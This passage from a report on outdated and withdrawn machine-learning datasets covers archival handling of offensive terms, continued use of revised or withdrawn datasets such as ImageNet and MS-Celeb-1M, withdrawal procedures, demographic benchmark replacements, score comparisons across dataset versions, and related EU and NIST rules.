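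Other archives set limits on this practice. University of Toronto Libraries' *When a record title includes an offensive term supplied by the creator* allows archivists to remove a term if people can still find and understand the record without it. In one example, they replaced a slur against Indigenous women with "[racist slur]" in the catalogue, added a note about the change and left the original title on the physical item. Archivists add current terminology whether or not they keep the old term, so that people can search without typing the offensive one. Harvard's Schlesinger Library lists circumstances in which archivists may keep an outdated term, including when it helps people find the material or when the person who created or donated the material prefers it.

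A dataset's curator can keep the original and current labels in separate columns, much as an archive shows an old term beside its replacement. The archive's reader sees both terms at once, but a training program usually reads only one column. The curator should therefore make the current label the default, so that a developer has to choose the old one deliberately.

Some old categories have no single current equivalent. Jo and Gebru (2019) note in *Lessons from Archives* that the US census offered three options for race in 1860 and eight in 1890. A curator can merge several old categories into a broader current one, but can't split an old category without more information about each person. For example, a curator can't tell from the Adult dataset's label "Asian or Pacific Islander" which of the two later categories a person would have chosen.

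Jo and Gebru also recommend that dataset makers record how they make decisions, as archivists do. At the Hoover Archives in California, a committee decides what to collect, and professional curators then judge each source and note what they discard. Such a record would let a later curator see whether somebody chose a category deliberately or copied it from an older list. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that this takes staff and money, and that machine learning datasets are usually much larger than archives' collections.

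### Why a revision may change little

A revision has no effect on developers who keep using the old version. Only one of the 65 image models in Luccioni and Crawford's survey used the revised ImageNet. The full results show what the others used:

| Version used for training | All 65 models | 20 models newer than the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Official 2011 version | 24 | 9 |
| Google's version of 2011 data | 32 | 4 |
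| Microsoft's version | 6 | 6 |
| Reduced version (ImageNet-21K-P) | 2 | 0 |
| Revised version of 2021 | 1 | 1 |

Other websites still had copies of the 2011 version, and large companies had their own. Google's version has two extra categories, and Microsoft's lists the categories in a different order, but both still contain the categories for people that the revision removed. As a result, 19 of the 20 newer models learned from those categories.

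Luccioni and Crawford did not ask developers why they used the old data. One likely reason is that developers needed to compare their results with those of earlier models. The survey covers models from one software library, so it can't show how many commercial products used either version.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Peng and colleagues studied what happened to two datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, after their makers withdrew them in April 2019. DukeMTMC consisted of video from Duke University's campus for testing programs that follow people from one camera to another. Critics had objected to both datasets because the people in them had not consented. These withdrawals were about privacy, not outdated norms, but copies of a dataset can spread in the same way whatever the reason for its withdrawal.

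The researchers gathered papers that cited the two datasets, LFW or their best-known derivatives, and examined a sample of 946 to see which data each one used. For the withdrawn datasets, the sample was about a fifth of the papers they had found. It contained these uses in papers published in 2020:

| Form of the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative dataset | 72 | 17 |
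| Model already trained on it | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in one year. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers could not find every derivative. But some of the papers may have been under review, or their experiments finished, before the withdrawal.

The withdrawal of DukeMTMC restricted access to the original files, which Peng and colleagues could no longer find anywhere. But DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of pictures cropped from the video, stayed available, and 63 of the 73 uses involved it. MS-Celeb-1M was easier to get because someone had uploaded it to a file-sharing site within two months. Twenty GitHub pages still offered models trained on it.

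Neither the MS-Celeb-1M team nor the DukeMTMC team clearly told users to stop using its dataset. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's makers apologised in the university's student newspaper, but not on the dataset's website, which simply disappeared. The datasets' licences also disappeared from their official websites, so users could no longer easily check what they were allowed to do.

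A clear explanation may also fail to stop people from using a withdrawn dataset. The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images explained their decision and asked people to delete their copies, but Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) report in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* that the dataset was still circulating widely two years later. The paper gives no figures showing whether the request reduced its use.

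There seems to be no newer count comparable to Peng and colleagues', and making one would be difficult. In 42 of 446 cases, they could not tell which dataset a paper had used, often because its authors had confused a dataset with one of its derivatives. Of the 60 papers they checked for access information, only six gave a web address for the data.

### A procedure for withdrawal

Luccioni and colleagues propose that a curator who withdraws a dataset publish a report with six parts:

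1. The reasons, including who is at risk and over what period.
2. A plan for ending access, announcing the decision and dealing with derivatives.
3. A way to appeal.
4. A timeline.
5. Rules for researchers who need access later.
6. A check by conferences that new papers do not use the dataset.

They illustrate this with an invented collection of six million faces that a laboratory gathered from the internet to train programs to recognise emotions. The laboratory emails everyone who downloaded it, allows 30 days for appeals and answers each one within 15 days. It keeps one copy for researchers who want to audit systems, but refuses access to anyone who wants to train a face or emotion recognition program. This plan works only because the laboratory kept a list of who downloaded the data.

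The proposal also includes a permanent identifier for every dataset, like a journal article's DOI, and a central register of withdrawn datasets. An identifier would let a curator replace the files with the report without breaking old references. Luccioni and colleagues cite research that found identifiers for only about 3 percent of computer vision datasets. They want a large conference or professional body to run the register, because somebody has to pay to keep it up to date. They accept that a curator facing a lawsuit may not be able to publish every reason for a withdrawal.

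Many datasets no longer have an active curator, and some curators have reasons to do nothing. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that companies gain little by retiring benchmarks on which their own models do well. The researchers would let government agencies and industry panels, as well as curators, retire a benchmark, provided its makers can appeal to independent experts. This would help with abandoned datasets, though a panel would have to say whose current norms it was applying.

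Dataset hosts follow only parts of these proposals. Longjohn and colleagues report that Kaggle and Hugging Face, two large hosts, can issue permanent identifiers. Papers With Code kept a page for 80 Million Tiny Images with a prominent warning not to use it. But other hosts, including Zenodo and Mendeley, see their job as providing storage and do not review uploads.

Conferences can enforce a withdrawal because researchers rely on them to publish papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tells authors in its ethics guidelines not to use a dataset that its creators have taken offline, except to audit or criticise it. That rule does not cover faulty datasets that remain online, such as the old German Credit file.

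### Replacements with demographic labels

A replacement can use new sources and categories, as Folktables does for Adult. Two recent image datasets were designed to test whether models work equally well for different groups of people, but get their demographic labels in different ways.

Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues at Meta released FACET in 2023. It has about 32,000 pictures showing 50,000 people, whom annotators sorted into 52 categories, mostly jobs and activities such as "guitarist" and "nurse". The annotators also recorded each person's apparent skin tone, age group and gender presentation. Researchers can use these labels to check, for example, whether a model recognises masculine-looking and feminine-looking nurses equally well. FACET is for evaluation only, and its licence forbids training on it.

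FACET avoids labels such as "snob", but its demographic labels are still strangers' guesses. Its categories deliberately overlap with ImageNet's, which makes existing models easier to test but also means that some categories have old-fashioned names, such as "lawman" and "repairman".

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony's FHIBE, a dataset of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants gave consent, were paid and reported their own details, such as age, pronouns and ancestry. They can withdraw their consent later. An earlier dataset, Casual Conversations, also used paid volunteers who reported their own age and gender. Luccioni and Crawford call such projects a first step.

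FHIBE handles consent and guesswork better than FACET does, but it is small, with an average of about 24 people per country or territory, too few for reliable comparisons within most of them. People who volunteer for a paid photography project may also differ from those in ordinary photographs. Neither dataset could replace ImageNet's 14 million pictures for training. Researchers can use either one to test whether a model performs worse for some groups, but not whether an old dataset caused the difference.

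### Comparing scores on old and new versions

Even small differences between versions of a dataset can make scores hard to compare. Longjohn and colleagues describe how researchers used several versions of Iris, a classic table of flower measurements, without realising that they differed. The differences they show affect only three flowers, but Iris has just 150, so one extra mistake lowers a model's accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points.

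With yes-or-no labels, a researcher can calculate how much a revision could change an old score. Suppose a curator reverses a share p of the labels, and a model had matched a share b of those labels before the change. It now matches only the ones it previously got wrong, so

new score = old score + p(1 − 2b)

Reversing a label changes whether a model's answer to that one item counts as correct, so the model's score can rise or fall by at most the share of labels reversed. If the curator reverses 4 percent of the labels, a model that scored 91 percent on the old version will score between 87 and 95 percent on the new one. The gap between two models can change by up to 8 points, so even if nobody can run either model again, the curator knows that a lead of 10 points would survive the revision but a lead of 3 points might not.

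If the models are still available, researchers should test them on both versions and also report their accuracy on the labels that stayed the same. Here are invented results for 1,000 comments, of which a curator relabelled 40:

| | 960 unchanged comments | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 93.8% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Model B | 92.2% | 92.0% | 89.0% |

Model B scores higher on the old version only because it matches 35 of the 40 outdated labels, while model A matches 10. Model A is slightly better on the comments whose labels did not change (first column). A single score on either version would not show these differences separately.

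Luccioni and Crawford note that many papers now report scores on both the original ImageNet test set and ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version from 2020. ImageNet-ReaL allows several labels for a picture that shows several things and gives none to about 3,500 pictures. Its makers wanted to correct mistakes and overly restrictive labels, but reporting both scores would also work for datasets revised because of outdated norms.

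San Joaquin and colleagues argue that benchmarks are easier to replace than training datasets, because developers can run existing models on a new test immediately, whereas a new training dataset requires new training. They also sensibly suggest assuming that any test carried out before a revision used the old version. It would be unsafe to assume that later tests used the new version, since most of the newer models in Luccioni and Crawford's survey still used old data. Every published score therefore needs to include the version number of the dataset used.

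### When to keep the old version available

Researchers sometimes need a faulty dataset to study its faults. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION-400M, found misogynistic and pornographic material in the dataset but opposed withdrawing it. The paper argued that withdrawal is often a step backwards, because outsiders lose access while the underlying problems remain. Companies had kept most datasets of that size private, so LAION-400M offered a rare chance to see what such data contain. Crawford and Paglen similarly worry about datasets that disappear after people have built systems with them.

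This argument is strongest when the harm comes from using the data to train or score systems. Old labels marking which jokes are offensive do little damage on a page that clearly describes them as a record of opinions from 2012. The argument is weaker when the data expose people, as photographs taken without consent do, because each new copy can add to the harm. A curator could keep one copy of such data and decide on each access request individually, as Peng and colleagues recommend for riskier datasets.

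Luccioni and colleagues suggest dividing WordNet similarly. The present version could remain available for historical research, with a note about its age, while developers use a newer derivative in current systems.

Withdrawing a dataset does not change models that developers have already trained on it. Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete such models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Ever, a photo storage company, to delete customers' photographs and the models it had trained on them, because it had deceived customers about how it used their pictures. An outdated label alone would not give the agency the same grounds for such an order.

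### Legal and standards requirements

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Developers must record where the data came from and what they assume the data measure. They must also look for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law forbids.

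The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act would cover some outdated norms indirectly, though it does not mention them. For example, it would apply if an old column for marital status led a lender's system to discriminate illegally against women. It also requires developers to consider the setting where a system will be used, which could be a reason to reject judgements from another period. But a label can be insulting or old-fashioned without causing illegal discrimination, and the article applies only to high-risk systems, which do not automatically include general chatbots. The Act sets no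 maximum age for data and does not require developers to recheck old judgements.

In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that datasets may become "stale or outdated relative to deployment context". "Context" could include social conventions, but NIST does not say so or explain how to decide when one is outdated. The framework is also voluntary, so developers do not have to act on the warning.
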